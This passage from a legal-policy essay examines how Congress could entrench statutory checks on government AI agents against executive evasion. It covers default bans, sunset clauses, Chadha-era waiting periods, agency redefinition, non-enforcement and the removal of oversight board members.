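A default ban gives stronger protection because an agency needs a new law before it can proceed, so the ban stays in place when Congress is deadlocked. The Posse Comitatus Act has imposed such a ban on police work by soldiers since 1878, and O'Keefe uses it as a model for the ban on AI in his Protected Use Cases. He concedes that the current Congress cannot limit how broad future approvals will be. One paragraph in an annual defence bill could approve every AI system the Pentagon owns, and the Insurrection Act shows how broad an exception can become.

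Congress could also try to make the check technically hard to remove. If an agency's databases released records only through an external gate, removing the gate would mean rebuilding connections to many other systems. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish this functional entrenchment, which makes change difficult, from formal entrenchment, which forbids it. But the Pentagon moved its targeting system off Claude within months, so technical lock-in may delay a determined agency only briefly, and it can tie the public to a poor vendor in the meantime.

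### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Congress might prefer to let agencies relax a check when necessary but keep the power to overrule them. It used to write vetoes of this kind into many statutes, including the one at issue in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to stay in the country. The statute let either chamber of Congress reverse that decision, and the House did so in 1975 without a Senate vote or the president's signature.

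The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that the House had acted legislatively by changing his legal rights, so the Constitution required a vote in both chambers and a chance for the president to veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would invalidate similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

One of those statutes was the National Emergencies Act, which had let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. Congress amended it in 1985 to require a resolution that goes to the president for signature. That change allowed Trump to veto both 2019 resolutions to end his border emergency.

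A mandate could still require an agency to notify Congress of a plan to weaken a check and then wait, say, 60 days before acting on it. *Chadha* left such waiting periods intact. Congress would probably need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to block a change the president supported, but people it would harm would have time to go to court before it took effect.

### Letting the power expire instead of the check

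A sunset on the mandate would help a president who disliked it, because the check would lapse if Congress did nothing. It makes more sense to keep the mandate permanent and put the sunset on the power it restrains. For example, Congress could let the FBI's AI agents search stored messages for four years. The FBI would then need Congress to renew the power, and Congress could refuse if the agents had been skipping checks.

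A law's expiry date can give even a minority party considerable influence. Senate Democrats warned that Trump's choice of intelligence chief would make it harder to extend Section 702 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*). Section 702 lapsed nine days later.

That lapse also showed that a transition clause can weaken a sunset, since existing court approvals let the surveillance continue for up to a year. A narrower clause could let an agent finish a search that a judge had already approved for one target, but not start new ones. Drafters should also keep the check in force after the power expires, because the agency will still hold the data it collected.

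Emergencies weaken sunset clauses too. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reassured critics by giving 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A legislature that fears blame for the next attack may renew a power without looking closely at how agencies have used it.

### Repeal without a vote

Posner and Vermeule describe how a legislature could get around an entrenched ban on bicycles in a park. It could define bicycles as vehicles made before 1900, tell the police to ignore cyclists, or rename the park a recreational area. They argue that courts recognize such evasions in other areas of law. But the executive branch can use similar methods without legislation, and courts may take years to respond.

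An agency can remove most of a law's effect by redefining its terms. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defence act that included the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires many companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. In March 2025 the Treasury used an exemption power in that law to redefine "reporting company" to cover only foreign companies. This exempted every company formed in the United States, the overwhelming majority of those the law had covered. Agencies could do the same to an authorization mandate that let them exempt "low-risk" AI systems.

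The TikTok ban is a clear case of non-enforcement. In 2024 Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the pause repeatedly that year. The Attorney General also assured technology companies in letters that they had not broken the law. A mandate for government AI would be even more vulnerable to non-enforcement, because the government would have to enforce it against itself.

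Officials can also reinterpret an oversight body's powers. *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration restricted a board that hears challenges to dismissals and other discipline, asserting that the secretary of state has the final say. The board still exists and has new members, so a public list of oversight bodies would not show the change.

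Board members have become easier to remove. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably extends to other boards that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in court. Congress could take powers back from such boards, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the president would probably veto the attempt.

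The dismissals of January 2025 left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with one member. The Record reports that the board could not open or close projects, although staff could continue approved work. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July, describing the question as whether Congress had placed any restriction on the president's power to remove members. The court then waited for a decision in *Slaughter*. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to protect the board's independence from the president.

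In July 2026 Trump also removed the leadership of the Election Assistance Commission. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that career staff could continue daily operations, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards. If a similar commission had to approve every update to an external gate, vacancies could leave the gate applying an outdated rule after a ruling such as *Chatrie*.

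The National Labor Relations Board has partly solved the problem of losing its quorum. After regaining a quorum in December 2025, it authorized its regional directors to keep processing charges and running elections if it lost its quorum again, according to the law firm Proskauer. An AI oversight board could give its permanent staff similar standing authority to inspect logs and send them to a court.

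| How officials could weaken a mandate | Possible safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the oversight board empty | Suspend the AI agents' access until the board has a quorum | Lawful work stops, and senators could cause this by refusing to confirm members |
| Dismiss the inspectors | Send logs to a court as well | Judges need technical staff to read them |
| Waive the check | Allow only single-case emergency overrides | No quick fix for a rule that fails in many cases |
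| Redefine a term | Define terms in the statute, with no power to exempt whole classes | Definitions become outdated |
| Decline to enforce | Let people whom the act harms sue | More lawsuits, some of them weak |

Suspending access is the most promising of these because it would reverse the president's incentives. Today a president who dislikes oversight gains by leaving a board empty. If an empty board meant that investigators lost their AI agents, that president would have a reason to nominate members.

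### The democratic objection

All these protections make it harder for voters to change the law. Gilbert (2019) argues in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that entrenchment makes law stable and predictable but frustrates democratic majorities. This objection is especially strong for software, because a human official may find a sensible way around an absurd rule, while a gate applies the rule to everyone until someone changes the code.

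Suppose a payment gate's rules omit a new type of flood relief, so the gate rejects thousands of lawful claims. Under an ordinary statute, Congress could correct the rules by majority vote. If changing them took two-thirds of the Senate, 34 senators could block the correction, even if most voters wanted the money paid. They might also demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

A fair response is to protect the duty to check more strongly than the details of the check. Engineers and agency lawyers could correct the flood relief rule the same day and publish the change. Only a new statute could let AI act without a warrant or an appropriation that the law still required. Some changes would be hard to classify, so a court would sometimes have to decide which procedure applied. A majority could still abolish the mandate, but its members would have to vote openly to do so.
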